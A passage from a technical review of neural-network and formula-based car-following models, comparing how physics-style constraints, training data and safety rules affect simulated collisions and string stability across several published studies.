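$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(\hat a_i-a_i)^2+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial v_i}\right)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(-\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_i}\right)+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(-\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial r_i}\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat a_i$ is the recorded acceleration, $a_i$ is the predicted acceleration, and the weights $\lambda$ set the penalty for each violation. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is $\max(0,x)$, which turns negative numbers into zero. The last two terms have minus signs because a negative derivative with respect to spacing or relative speed is a violation.

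The program computes the derivatives by automatic differentiation, which breaks the network into simple operations with known derivatives and combines them using the chain rule. For example, suppose a toy network has one unit, $h=\tanh(0.1s-3)$, and output $a=-0.5h$. At a spacing of 30 m, $h$ changes by 0.1 per metre and $a$ by −0.5 per unit of $h$, so $\partial a/\partial s=-0.05$. This means the following car brakes slightly harder as its gap grows, which is wrong, so the ReLU term adds a penalty of 0.05 (times $\lambda_2$). The penalty depends on the network's weights, so the program can differentiate it with respect to them and adjust them to reduce it. If the output weight rises from −0.5 to zero or above, the penalty disappears and training depends only on the prediction error.

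The penalty is linear in the size of the violation, so its push on the derivative stays constant as the violation shrinks, whereas a squared penalty would push less and less. Training can therefore realistically eliminate violations at the training states rather than only reduce them. In the study, all three penalty terms fell steeply early in training and then levelled off.

### Results in simulation

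All the errors below are RMSEs from rollouts, including those for acceleration.

| Model | Acceleration, shortest gap (m/s²) | Spacing, shortest gap (m) | Acceleration, longest gap (m/s²) | Spacing, longest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | 0.204 | 0.261 | 0.221 | 0.394 |
| Physics-informed network | 0.207 | 0.272 | 0.227 | 2.573 |
| Plain LSTM | 0.209 | 0.305 | crashed | crashed |
| OVRV | 0.208 | 1.47 | 0.614 | 22.761 |

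At the shortest-gap setting, the acceleration errors are almost the same, but the largest spacing error is more than five times the smallest. Much of the 0.2 m/s² acceleration error probably comes from noise in the recorded acceleration, which no model can predict. When Li and colleagues computed acceleration over 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s, all four acceleration errors fell by about half.

Noise of this kind can hide differences that matter. If the noise is independent of the models' own errors, it adds the same amount to every squared error, so subtracting one squared error from another removes it. For OVRV and RACER, 0.208² − 0.204² = 0.0016, so OVRV's own error must be at least the square root of 0.0016, or 0.04 m/s², which is ten times the difference in the table. A steady bias of that size would change OVRV's settled gap by about 0.8 m (0.04 ÷ 0.052).

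At the longest-gap setting, the plain LSTM's one-step predictions still matched the test data. When the same network controlled the car, its acceleration became erratic and it hit the car ahead. The simulation kept running after the crash, and the 2023 version of the study reports a spacing error of 993 million metres and a speed error of 373 million metres per second, which exceeds the speed of light. The revised version replaces these figures with "N/A (crash)".

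At each step, the rollout moves the car using its speed from before the update, the method that Jin warns against. With steps of 0.1 s, this shifts the gap by only 10 cm for each 1 m/s change in relative speed, far too little to explain a crash from a gap of around 50 m.

### How a wrong sign can make a follower run away

The absurd figures suggest that the network did more than brake too late. Write $f_v$, $f_s$ and $f_r$ for the derivatives of acceleration with respect to speed, spacing and relative speed, and let $y$ be a small deviation from the settled gap behind a leader at constant speed. Then

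$$\ddot y+(f_r-f_v)\,\dot y+f_s\,y=0$$

This is the equation of a spring with friction. If the derivatives have the signs the constraints require, and none is zero, the spring pulls the gap back to its settled value and the friction damps the motion. If $f_s$ is negative, the spring pushes the gap away from that value, so a follower that is slightly too close speeds up, gets closer and speeds up again.

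With OVRV's values at the shortest-gap setting but the sign of $f_s$ reversed, a deviation doubles about every 5.4 seconds. The plain network would not necessarily limit this growth. The outputs of an LSTM layer lie between −1 and 1, but this network also passes the latest recorded state directly to its final layers, so its acceleration can probably keep rising as the state becomes more extreme. The study does not trace the network's response just before the crash, so it is uncertain whether the crash happened this way.

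A network can learn a response with the wrong sign without losing accuracy. When the sedan followed steadily, its gap and its speed rose together. OVRV's fitted values put the gap at 29.8 m at 20.1 m/s and 33.3 m at 24.5 m/s. The formulas $0.05\,(s-13.8-0.796v)$ and $-0.05\,(s-13.8-0.796v)$ both give zero acceleration along that whole line. They can be distinguished only during changes between speeds, when a gap 1 m off that line changes the acceleration by 0.05 m/s², a quarter of the 0.2 m/s² error that all four models share. The data therefore leave the sign of the response poorly determined, and RACER's penalty determines it. This would also explain why the penalty did not make RACER less accurate.

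### How much of the difference the constraints explain

Li and colleagues checked the networks' responses on the test data. At the shortest-gap setting, the plain LSTM broke the spacing constraint about 60% of the time. They write that it obeyed the other two constraints, but their next sentence suggests it obeyed the speed constraint only briefly. The physics-informed network broke the speed and spacing constraints about 50% of the time each. RACER broke none.

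These rates are a poor guide to how well the models drove. At the setting where Li and colleagues report them, neither of the networks that broke the constraints crashed, and the physics-informed network's spacing error was only 1 cm larger than RACER's. OVRV cannot break the constraints, because its derivatives are constants with the right signs, yet it had the largest spacing error of any model that finished. One reason is that the rate counts small violations the same as large ones. If $f_s$ is −0.005 instead of −0.052, a deviation takes about 40 seconds to double, and the test portion of the data lasts only about a minute.

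It is also hard to tell how much of RACER's success comes from the penalty, because RACER has an extra input and a modified structure too. The study did not test RACER with the penalty switched off, which would show whether the structure alone prevents the crash. The tables also give one result per model and setting. Networks start from random weights, so another training run might have produced a plain LSTM that avoided the crash in the longest-gap test, or one that crashed in the other test.

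The hand-written formula, OVRV, was also at a disadvantage in the RACER study. Gunter and colleagues had already fitted it to the same car, with a spacing error of 2.4 m on the oscillatory run at the longest-gap setting, about a tenth of the 22.8 m in the RACER study. The test portions may differ, but hardly by enough to explain the difference in error. Gunter and colleagues chose the constants that gave the smallest speed error in a rollout, and they included a sensor delay of almost one second. Li and colleagues left out the delay and fitted the constants to acceleration one step at a time. Their fitted standstill gap for this setting was 0.3 mm, so the follower would stop almost touching the leader.

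This weakens the comparison with the physics-informed network, which was trained partly to match the badly fitted formula. (The study prints the weight on that part of the loss as $1-\alpha$ in one place and $1+\alpha$ in another. With the second version, the formula would always have more weight than the recorded data.) Li and colleagues conclude that putting a physical model into the loss may harm performance. Their result is at least as consistent with the simpler conclusion that a network should not imitate a formula that drives badly.

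### A penalty is not a guarantee

RACER's "perfect adherence" to the constraints means that the program found no violations at about 600 points, taken a tenth of a second apart over about a minute of test data. All of them came from the same kind of driving as the training data, with the leader moving at between 20.1 and 24.5 m/s. The test therefore doesn't show how the network responds 10 m behind a leader, or behind one that is braking to a stop. The penalty applies only to states in the training data, so the derivatives can take any sign elsewhere.

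The penalty also covers only part of how RACER responds to spacing. It uses the derivatives with respect to the current state, but the acceleration also depends on the recent sequence that the LSTM processes. Suppose an extra metre of current spacing raises the acceleration by 0.05 m/s², while an extra metre throughout the recent sequence lowers it by 0.10 m/s². The penalty is zero, even though the follower's acceleration ends up 0.05 m/s² lower when the gap grows by a metre and stays there, which is the wrong response. The study's count of violations would also miss this if it used the same derivatives.

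A stricter method builds the constraint into the network's structure. *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks for Learning and Control of Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes both this method and the option of adding a term to the loss. *Physics-Constrained Neural ODEs for Learning Traffic Dynamics and Trajectories* (2026) uses a special structure to model how traffic slows as a road fills up. If all the weights in a network are positive and every unit applies an increasing function, the output can only rise when an input rises. The paper then rescales the output so that speed falls from its free-flow value on an empty road to zero on a full one.

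A car-following network could work in the same way if its inputs were the spacing, the relative speed and the *negative* of the follower's speed. It would then satisfy all three constraints in every state, with no need to check them on test data. OVRV is in effect the smallest such network, a single unit with weights of 0.052 on spacing, 0.236 on relative speed and 0.041 on negative speed. Any faults in its driving are therefore ones that the constraints don't rule out.

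### Crashes with all three constraints satisfied

In the earlier example with a stationary car, the longest-gap version of OVRV satisfied all three constraints and still crashed. A model that always accelerates at 1 m/s² would also satisfy them, because its three derivatives are zero, and it would crash too. The shortest-gap version of OVRV responds more strongly to spacing and relative speed, but it also crashes.

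Put the follower 80 m behind a stationary car at 30 m/s. Steady braking at 5.6 m/s² would stop it in time. Jin gives about 9 m/s² as emergency braking on a dry road, so this is well within a car's ability. The formula does the following:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Braking by the formula (m/s²) | Steady braking needed from here (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
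| 1 | 25.1 | 52.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 20.2 | 29.9 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 10.1 |
| 3.9 | 11.9 | 0 | 4.0 | – |

The follower hits the stationary car after about 3.9 seconds at about 12 m/s (43 km/h). Its braking weakens as it gets closer because, in a linear formula, each metre per second of lost speed reduces braking by 0.28 m/s², while each metre of lost gap adds only 0.052 m/s². The signs are right throughout, but the follower needed braking that increases steeply at short gaps. The IDM has this property, though in this case its initial braking is 23.6 m/s², more than the tyres of an ordinary car can deliver.

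A braking leader is a fairer test than a stationary car for a formula fitted to motorway following. In this example, both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, separated by the formula's equilibrium gap of 33.7 m, when the leader brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. After one second, the follower is braking at only 1.8 m/s², and it hits the leader after about 3.4 seconds at roughly 15 m/s. A driver who took one second to react and then braked as hard as the leader would have stopped with almost 9 m to spare.

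Neither calculation predicts what the sedan would do. Gunter and colleagues caution that a collision in their simulations might not happen on the road, because real cars also have emergency braking systems that the formula leaves out. Their own fitted version of the formula includes the delay of almost a second, which would make the follower brake even later.

The constraints do not secure string stability either, for which *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* gives a separate test:

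$$\frac12-\frac{f_r}{f_v}-\frac{f_s}{f_v^2}>0$$

For OVRV at the shortest-gap setting, the left side is 0.5 + 5.7 − 30.4, or about −24, so the model clearly fails the string stability condition. It also fails at the longest-gap setting. Gunter and colleagues found that all seven real car models they tested were string unstable too. They also put seven sedans of the Vehicle A type in a line behind a leader that slowed by 6 mph. The slowdown grew from car to car until it reached 25 mph, and the last sedan dropped below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which returned control to the driver. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* therefore trains its network for string stability as well as for the correct direction of response.

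Avoiding a collision takes a rule about distances and braking rates. Jin lists several such rules, including a minimum gap, a limit on braking and a safe stopping distance of

$$v\,\tau'+\frac{v^2}{2\beta}$$

where $\tau'$ is the reaction time and $\beta$ the braking rate. At 30 m/s, with a reaction time of one second and emergency braking of 9 m/s², this comes to 80 m, exactly the gap in the first example. With the comfortable 1.67 m/s² that Jin uses for normal driving, it is almost 300 m.

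It is unclear whether RACER would brake harder or less hard than OVRV in an emergency, because Li and colleagues tested it only on the oscillatory runs. In the revised version, they describe its errors as "best-case performance under controlled conditions" and list sudden braking at the end of a queue among the situations their data do not cover.

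## Collision counts when models are tested across several datasets

The plain network in the RACER study was trained on about eight minutes of one drive and crashed while following a single leader. One crash gives little idea of how often such networks fail. Two larger studies counted collisions over many recorded car-following episodes. In both, ordinary networks hit the leader in some episodes, but hand-written formulas never did. One of these studies also trained a family of networks that never crashed, including versions with no penalty for wrong responses. That result weakens the case that missing rules cause the crashes.

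### Five models on six sets of recordings

Chen and colleagues published *FollowNet* in 2023 as a common test for car-following models. It holds 80,908 events from six datasets, each event with one follower behind one leader for at least 15 seconds. HighD supplies 12,540 events and NGSIM 1,930. DAS1 (16,658) and DAS2 (24,247) come from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a 2014 US Department of Transportation trial of radio links between cars, and are named after its recording systems. The self-driving projects Waymo (1,440) and Lyft (24,093) supply the rest. Chen and colleagues split each dataset at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for the final test.

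They compared two formulas, the IDM and the older Gazis–Herman–Rothery (GHR) model, with three learned models: a plain feedforward network, an LSTM and a reinforcement learner based on DDPG, the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues had used. All five compute an acceleration from the spacing, the follower's speed and the relative speed. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the best candidates, chose each formula's constants to minimise the mean squared spacing error.

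The two ordinary networks were also trained on spacing error. These networks output an acceleration, so the program must move the simulated car before it can compute a spacing. The training therefore reflected at least some of the consequences of the networks' own actions, so training purely on recorded accelerations cannot explain the collisions in this study.

The table gives each model's number of collisions in the test events and its typical spacing error, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error. The IDM, the GHR model and the reinforcement learner had no collisions in any of the six sets.

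| Recordings | Test events | Plain network, collisions | LSTM, collisions | Plain network, error (m) | LSTM, error (m) | IDM, error (m) | Reinforcement learner, error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighD | 1,881 | 75 (4.0%) | 7 (0.4%) | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| DAS1 | 2,499 | 291 (11.6%) | 274 (11.0%) | 7.5 | 8.4 | 19.2 | 14.1 |
| DAS2 | 3,637 | 87 (2.4%) | 56 (1.5%) | 4.9 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 9.5 |
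| Waymo | 216 | 10 (4.6%) | 1 (0.5%) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| NGSIM | 289 | 1 (0.3%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Lyft | 3,614 | 0 | 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 9.3 |

Chen and colleagues' preprint of May 2023 gives the plain network's HighD collision rate as 39.87%, but the published version gives it as 39.87 per thousand. The published unit is correct, since 75 collisions in 1,881 events is 39.87 per thousand, or 4.0%.

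Across all six datasets, the plain network collided in 464 of 12,136 test events (3.8%) and the LSTM in 343 (2.8%). DAS1 alone accounts for 63% of the plain network's collisions and 80% of the LSTM's, so these averages depend heavily on which recordings a benchmark includes. A model with no collisions in all 12,136 events probably has a true rate below about 1 in 4,000 on similar traffic, but zero collisions in the 216 Waymo events alone would be compatible with a rate of up to 1.4%.

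The random split made the test easy, which makes the networks' collisions look worse. They collided on the same kinds of road that their training data came from, and in some cases in the same traffic. All the NGSIM events, for instance, come from one stretch of motorway between 4:00 and 4:15 in the afternoon.

### Spacing error was a poor guide to collisions

On HighD, the typical errors of the plain network and the LSTM differ by 12 cm, yet the plain network collided more than ten times as often as the LSTM. On Lyft, the plain network had a slightly larger error than on HighD but no collisions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Lyft drivers' large gaps explain this. If the real gap was 40 m, a simulated car can drift 10 m too close without colliding. At 80 km/h, the gap of about one second typical of HighD is only about 22 m, so the same drift would use up nearly half of it.

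More data did not prevent collisions either. The DAS1 training set has about 11,660 events of at least 15 seconds, or more than 48 hours of car-following, and models trained on it had the highest collision rates in the study.

Chen and colleagues also tested the models on 30-second events from HighD. The plain network collided in 17 of about 197 events (8.6%) and the LSTM in 14 (7.1%), while the other three models again had no collisions. The LSTM's rate was 19 times its rate on the 15-second events. If the risk were the same in every second, doubling the length would have roughly doubled the rate. Some of the increase may come from errors that build up over a rollout, and some from having far fewer events to train on, if Chen and colleagues retrained the networks on the 30-second events.

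The benchmark's time-to-collision (TTC) scores add little to the collision counts. On DAS1, it reports a "minimum" TTC of 33.8 s for the plain network, which crashed 291 times, and 29.7 s for the IDM, which did not crash. TTC falls towards zero just before a car hits its leader, so 33.8 s cannot be the lowest value in those events. The figures are presumably averages over events, and an average can stay high even when one event in nine ends in a crash.

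### How the other three models avoided collisions

The IDM's collision record on DAS1 came with an error of 19 m, where the average gap was only around 25 m. A follower that never collides can be closer to its leader than the recorded driver was by at most the recorded gap, so much of this error probably comes from followers that dropped far behind. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* warns about such results, saying that models with built-in collision avoidance "mask risk and dominate simulation-based safety evaluation". HighD is the stronger evidence for the formulas because neither the IDM nor the GHR model collided there, although the IDM's typical error was only 34 cm larger than the plain network's and the GHR model's was 3 cm smaller.

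The GHR model is an odd case for anyone who thinks that the rational driving constraints prevent crashes. It sets the acceleration to

$$a=c\,v^m\,\frac{r}{s^{\,l}}$$

after a reaction time, with fitted constants $c$, $m$ and $l$. Suppose all three are positive. When the leader pulls away, so that $r$ is positive, a larger gap lowers the acceleration and a higher own speed raises it. Both responses break the constraints. The formula also has no preferred distance, because it gives zero acceleration at equal speeds whether the gap is 2 m or 200 m.

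It avoids collisions in another way. In the simplest case, with $m=0$, $l=1$ and no reaction time, the acceleration is $c$ times the rate of change of the gap divided by the gap, which integrates to

$$v=v_{\text{start}}+c\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{s_{\text{start}}}\right)$$

As the gap shrinks towards zero, the logarithm falls without limit, so the speed reaches zero while some gap remains. With $c$ = 15 m/s, a car that starts at 25 m/s and 30 m behind its leader has stopped by the time the gap is 5.7 m, however the leader brakes. This assumes the car can brake without limit, and the fitted exponents may differ from the simple case. But braking that rises steeply at short gaps is what protects the follower, and the IDM has this property too, while the linear OVRV formula lacks it. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) found a similar division among hand-written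 models. Cars simulated with two formulas that lack a hard minimum distance hit the leader in two of 60 congested sequences, while cars simulated with the IDM and the Gipps model never did.

The reinforcement learner had a penalty for collisions in its reward. At each step of a simulated event, it received

$$R=\max\!\left(-\log\left|\frac{s_{\text{sim}}-s_{\text{rec}}}{s_{\text{rec}}}\right|,\;1\right)+\text{penalty if the cars collide}$$

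The event ended at a collision, so an agent that crashed also lost at least one point for every step that remained. The lower limit of 1 encourages the agent to keep going, but if the logarithm is natural, it also gives every spacing error above 37% the same reward. A follower 40% too far back then earns as much at that step as one 300% too far back. This may be one reason why the agent's spacing error was larger than both networks' in all six sets, though it was smaller than the IDM's in five of them.

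The agent drove far too jerkily to be usable. Its mean absolute jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 33.4 m/s³ on HighD, against 0.04 for the LSTM and 0.09 for the IDM. At that rate, acceleration changes by more than 3 m/s² every tenth of a second. The benchmark also didn't include the same agent without the penalty, so it's unclear how much of the safety came from the penalty rather than the rest of the training.

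### Training on one dataset and testing on three

*FollowNet* tested each model on the same type of recordings it was trained on. In *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) also tested models on recordings from other roads. They used HighD and two NGSIM sites, Interstate 80 and US Highway 101, and kept only cars that followed one leader for at least 30 seconds. They fitted a plain network, a physics-informed network and the IDM to one dataset, then simulated each model's driving on the test portions of all three datasets. The physics-informed network followed the method of Mo and colleagues, in which the training loss penalises deviations from the IDM.

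Each table cell gives the number of collisions, then the average spacing error over the three sets. The average gives less weight to the sets that are hardest for the IDM.

| Training data | Plain network | Physics-informed network | IDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, Interstate 80 | 149 (7.7 m) | 108 (9.3 m) | 0 (6.2 m) |
| NGSIM, US 101 | 127 (8.1 m) | 76 (7.4 m) | 0 (13.6 m) |
| HighD | 249 (11.4 m) | 162 (8.5 m) | 0 (11.9 m) |

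Wang and colleagues report collision counts without the number of test trajectories, so the counts can't be converted to rates or compared with the results from *FollowNet*. The counts also combine all three test sets, so readers can't tell how many collisions happened on familiar roads and how many on new ones. Comparisons within the table are more reliable. Training the network to partly copy the IDM, a collision-free formula, cut collisions by 28% to 40%, depending on the training data, but did not eliminate them.

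The IDM's accuracy depended strongly on which dataset was used to fit its constants. Its error with constants from US 101 was more than twice that with constants from Interstate 80, and larger than any network's. Unlike the IDM, the networks also crashed when they became inaccurate.

### A small network trained on a language model's answers

The new method in this study, knowledge-informed deep learning (KIDL), does not learn from recorded accelerations. A language model supplies the answers, and a small network learns to reproduce them:

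1. The program draws 10,000 driving situations at random. Speeds range from 0 to 40 m/s, gaps from 0.1 to 100 m and relative speeds from −5 to 5 m/s, with averages of 15 m/s, 15 m and zero.
2. DeepSeek V2.5, a language model, receives each situation five times, with instructions to keep the driving safe and the acceleration within plausible limits. It reasons in words and gives an acceleration.
3. The most common of the five answers becomes the label. In one example, the model miscalculated the time to collision and answered −5 m/s², but its four other answers were 1 m/s², so the vote removed the error.
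4. A feedforward network with three inputs learns to predict these labels from the speed, the spacing and the relative speed.
5. Two penalty terms then correct the network's responses.

One penalty has the same form as RACER's and applies when the model violates monotonicity, meaning it responds in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues chose the penalty's weights by trying many combinations, and the weight for the follower's own speed ended up at zero. Their final network is therefore penalized for violating only two of the three rational driving constraints.

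The other penalty is for string instability. Its criterion comes from following a small disturbance down a line of identical cars. Write $f_s$, $f_v$ and $f_r$ for the derivatives of acceleration, as before. If a leader's speed swings gently up and down $\omega$ radians per second, the follower's speed swings at the same frequency, with the size multiplied by

$$|G(\omega)|=\left|\frac{f_s+i\omega f_r}{f_s-\omega^2+i\omega(f_r-f_v)}\right|$$

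String stability requires this factor to be no more than 1 at every frequency. Squaring the numerator and denominator and cancelling the terms they share leaves the condition

$$f_v^2-2f_s-2f_vf_r\;\ge\;0$$

This is the test that OVRV failed earlier, multiplied through by $2f_v^2$. At the shortest-gap setting, OVRV most amplifies swings that take about 36 seconds. They grow by 25% from each car to the next and would be almost five times their original size after seven cars. A stronger reaction to relative speed or to own speed makes the test easier to pass, while a stronger reaction to spacing makes it harder. A network can therefore have every response in the right direction and still amplify disturbances.

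The KIDL penalty applies to states in which a car can follow steadily at constant speed. The program finds these states on a grid, computes the left side of the condition at each one, and adds to the loss if the lowest value is negative. With only the monotonicity penalty, the network was string unstable at every such state. With both penalties, it was stable at all of them but slightly less accurate. The network was stable with a weight of 0.9, while spacing error was lowest at 0.6, where the network was still unstable. In a simulated line of 100 cars, a brief slowdown by the leader shrank as it passed back.

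### Zero collisions before any penalty

Wang and colleagues tested five versions of the network, which separate the effect of the labels from that of the penalties.

| Labels | Penalties | Collisions | Spacing error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 answers | none | 0 | 6.37 |
| One random answer per situation | none | 0 | 6.33 |
| Majority answer | none | 0 | 6.29 |
| Majority answer | monotonicity | 0 | 5.83 |
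| Majority answer | monotonicity and string stability | 0 | 5.59 |

Even the crudest version, which learned from every answer, including the miscalculated ones, had no collisions. The penalties reduced the spacing error by 11% in total. They also increased the network's average deviation from the language model's answers, relative to the size of the accelerations, from 21% to 34%. In a small trial on 25 trajectories, both versions with penalties matched the human drivers more closely than the language model did.

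These networks may have been safe because their training included the dangerous situations that recordings leave out. The sampling supports this explanation. If the program draws speed and spacing independently, as the description implies, about 22% of the 10,000 situations have a time gap of less than half a second. Real drivers rarely follow that closely, and rarely brake hard. *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* (Laughter, 2026) sorted 1,219 slowdowns in city traffic by their shape and found that only 4.8%, about 59, had the sharp onset typical of a driver hitting the brake. A network trained on recordings therefore has few examples of the situations where its response matters most. If this explanation is right, the constraints mainly make a model more accurate.

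Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with formulas. When they removed the physical constraints from their automated search, the resulting formula had a spacing error of 8.75 m on recordings from Interstate 80, compared with 1.27 m with the constraints. Both formulas had a collision rate of 0.0407%. This is weak support, however, because they fitted the constants separately to each test trajectory and penalised collisions while doing so, which could hide a dangerous formula. Two other versions of the search also gave exactly 0.0407%, which would be one event in about 2,460 and could be explained by a fault in a single recording.

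The penalties in KIDL could also have improved safety without the test showing it, because the model had no collisions even without them. The leaders were ordinary drivers in three sets of recordings, and a version without penalties might well have crashed behind a leader that braked harder. The sampled situations do not cover that case well, since they include very short gaps but no closing speed above 5 m/s. In the earlier example of a leader braking at 8 m/s² in front of OVRV, the closing speed exceeds 5 m/s within the first second.

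The labels may also explain the result. A language model told to drive safely probably brakes harder at short gaps than the drivers on Interstate 80 did, and its answers are free of the measurement noise in recorded accelerations. In that case, the safety rule came from the prompt. Language models don't always drive safely, though. GPT-3.5 collided in 8% of events in *GenFollower* when it predicted the follower's path directly. The KIDL networks differ from the plain networks in both the situations and the labels they were trained on, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

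### An experiment to separate the explanations

Besides random sampling, a network can get coverage by training on the unusual states that its own mistakes produce. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compared this kind of training with training on recordings alone, for a network that plans a car's path through a busy intersection in Frankfurt. When each network made a single six-second plan, the collision rates were almost equal, at 1.31% and 1.43%. When the networks replanned every second, and so had to start from states their own earlier plans had led to, the rates were 2.08% for the network trained on its own mistakes and 10.13% for the one trained on recordings alone. When they replanned every half second, the rates were 5.81% and 14.04%. Training on its own mistakes clearly reduced the network's collisions when it replanned, but the rate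 stayed well above zero. Results from an intersection also may not carry over to car-following, where the spacing-trained networks of *FollowNet* still crashed.

Wang and colleagues have results for only half of the combinations of data and penalty. The missing car-following experiment would involve training the same small network on each combination.

| Training situations and labels | No penalty | Monotonicity penalty |
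|---|---|---|
| Recorded situations, recorded accelerations | 127 to 249 collisions | no result |
| Recorded situations, language model's answers | no result | no result |
| Sampled situations, language model's answers | 0 collisions | 0 collisions |

If the missing rules caused the crashes, adding the penalty in the top row should bring collisions close to zero. The RACER result hints at this, but it comes from one network on one drive, and that network's structure was also modified. If coverage is the explanation, the penalty should make little difference in the top row, and the networks in the middle row should crash too, because the language model would have labelled only situations that human drivers got into. If the middle row had no collisions without a penalty, the language model's answers would be the explanation. Having the IDM label the sampled situations instead would show whether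 a language model is needed.

The test would also need leaders that brake hard enough to make some of the safer networks fail. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* has a suitable method, which copies the simulation at a chosen moment and makes the leader brake at a set rate in the copy. This method produced 4,200 tests from 700 scenarios. Running them on several networks for each combination of data and penalty, each network trained from different random starting weights, would show whether a difference in collisions comes from the combination or from chance variation between training runs.

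## Models fitted to human driving, with and without a safety rule

Few of the comparisons so far changed only the safety rule. *NOVA*, published in June 2026, comes closer to doing so. Abassi and colleagues fitted a short formula to recorded driving and used it to control simulated cars for up to 30 seconds, with and without a one-line braking rule. The cars crashed in 44.5% of runs with the formula alone and in 2.5% with the rule added.

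### A formula found by search

NOVA is a program for symbolic regression, which searches for the formula itself instead of adjusting the constants of one that people have chosen. It combines the speeds, the gap and simple functions of them into more than 10,000 candidate expressions, finds the best coefficients for each, and ranks them by how well they predict drivers left out of the fitting. The data are 4,765,788 moments of NGSIM driving by 3,060 drivers. The best short formula was

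$$a=-0.468+1.266\,\tanh(r)+0.194\,\frac{s}{v}$$

tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat beyond ±2, so the follower responds to closing at 2 m/s almost as strongly as to closing at 10 m/s. The last term contains the time gap, $s/v$, which settles at 2.41 s behind a leader at constant speed. This two-term law satisfies all three rational driving constraints, but under it the follower can never brake harder than 0.468 + 1.266 = 1.73 m/s², however short the gap.

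Smoothing probably contributes to the weak braking. Averaging over 15 frames (1.5 s) reduces half a second of braking at 6 m/s² to a peak of 2 m/s².

Abassi and colleagues then extended the law in two stages. They fitted separate coefficients for speeds below 10 m/s, from 10 to 22 m/s and above 22 m/s, and adjusted them for each driver's aggressiveness, measured by how much that driver's acceleration varies. Then they searched the remaining errors for a pattern and added a term that depends on the time to collision (TTC):

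$$3.197-3.223\,\tanh(\mathrm{TTC})$$

Both the two-term law and this extended law predict a smoothed acceleration 0.8 s in the future. For the drivers left out of the fitting, the two-term law explains 28.6% of the variance in that acceleration and the extended law explains 30.9%. The paper's headline accuracy, an RMSE of 1.376 m/s² and an R² of 15.57%, is for another variant, which also takes a past acceleration as input and predicts the average acceleration over the next second. That variant did not drive in the simulation.

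### Thirty seconds behind a recorded leader

The simulations started from recorded states of 100 held-out vehicles.

| Model | Crash rate | Speed error at 10 s (m/s) | Speed error at 30 s (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended law with override | 2.5% | 4.45 | 5.30 |
| Extended law alone | 44.5% | 5.52 | 8.92 |
| Two-term law alone | 3.5% | 4.61 | 5.45 |
| IDM | 0.01% | 6.27 | 9.15 |
| Constant speed | 34.4% | 9.52 | 12.57 |

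Cars using the extended law crashed more often than a car that ignored the car ahead and held its speed. They also crashed about 13 times as often as cars using the two-term law, although the extended law predicted acceleration more accurately. The difference between 2.5% and 3.5% may be due to chance. A rate of 0.01% means about one crash in 10,000 runs, so each vehicle must have supplied many starting points. Runs from the same vehicle are not independent.

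The IDM fitted human acceleration poorly, with an R² of −68%, but it almost never crashed. Its speed errors were larger than those of the extended law, with or without its override. The IDM was also badly string unstable. When the leader of a simulated line slowed from 22 to 14 m/s, the disturbance grew by 72% over 12 IDM followers, compared with 6% for the extended law with its override.

Some of this inaccuracy comes from Abassi and colleagues fitting the IDM to predicted accelerations. Xu and colleagues instead fitted it in rollouts on NGSIM's Interstate 80 recordings, with one set of constants for all drivers, giving a speed error of 1.13 m/s over the simulated drives. The two tests differ in other ways too, but a car driven by the IDM clearly doesn't have to be 6 m/s off after ten seconds.

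The override acts when the TTC falls below 1.5 s and makes the follower brake at 2 m/s² or more. This is mild braking, and whether it is enough depends on the closing speed $c$. With 1.5 s left, the gap is $1.5c$, so a follower behind a leader at constant speed needs to brake at

$$\frac{c^2}{2\times1.5\,c}=\frac{c}{3}$$

to avoid a collision. Braking at 2 m/s² is therefore enough for closing speeds up to 6 m/s. The median speed in the recordings was 7.7 m/s, so most followers probably closed more slowly than that. A car at 30 m/s approaching the end of a queue that moves at 5 m/s would need 8.3 m/s² at the same moment. The drop to 2.5% is a result for congested traffic, and the same thresholds would protect a car much less at motorway speeds.

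### Does reaction delay explain the crashes?

Abassi and colleagues attribute the crashes to the shifted training target rather than to the quality of the model. They argue that a driver's recorded acceleration already includes the driver's reaction delay, which provides a margin that a simulated controller cannot rely on.

The mismatch in timing should, by itself, make the follower safer. If a driver starts braking 0.8 s after the leader does, a law that correctly predicts the driver's acceleration 0.8 s ahead outputs that braking as soon as the leader slows, and the simulation applies it immediately. The simulated follower therefore brakes 0.8 s earlier than the driver did, and at 7.7 m/s a car covers about 6 m in that time.

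The two-term law is stronger evidence against the explanation. It has the same target but crashed in only 3.5% of runs without an override, so the shift alone can't explain a crash rate of 44.5%.

Xu and colleagues also included a response delay in their search, and a delay of 0.1 s, a single time step, gave the smallest errors in rollouts. They caution that this does not measure human reaction time. The result still suggests that a formula can reproduce human driving in a rollout without a long delay.

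A likelier cause is the TTC term. As printed, it has the wrong sign:

| Time to collision (s) | Acceleration added by the term (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | −0.01 |
| 1.5 | +0.28 |
| 1.0 | +0.74 |
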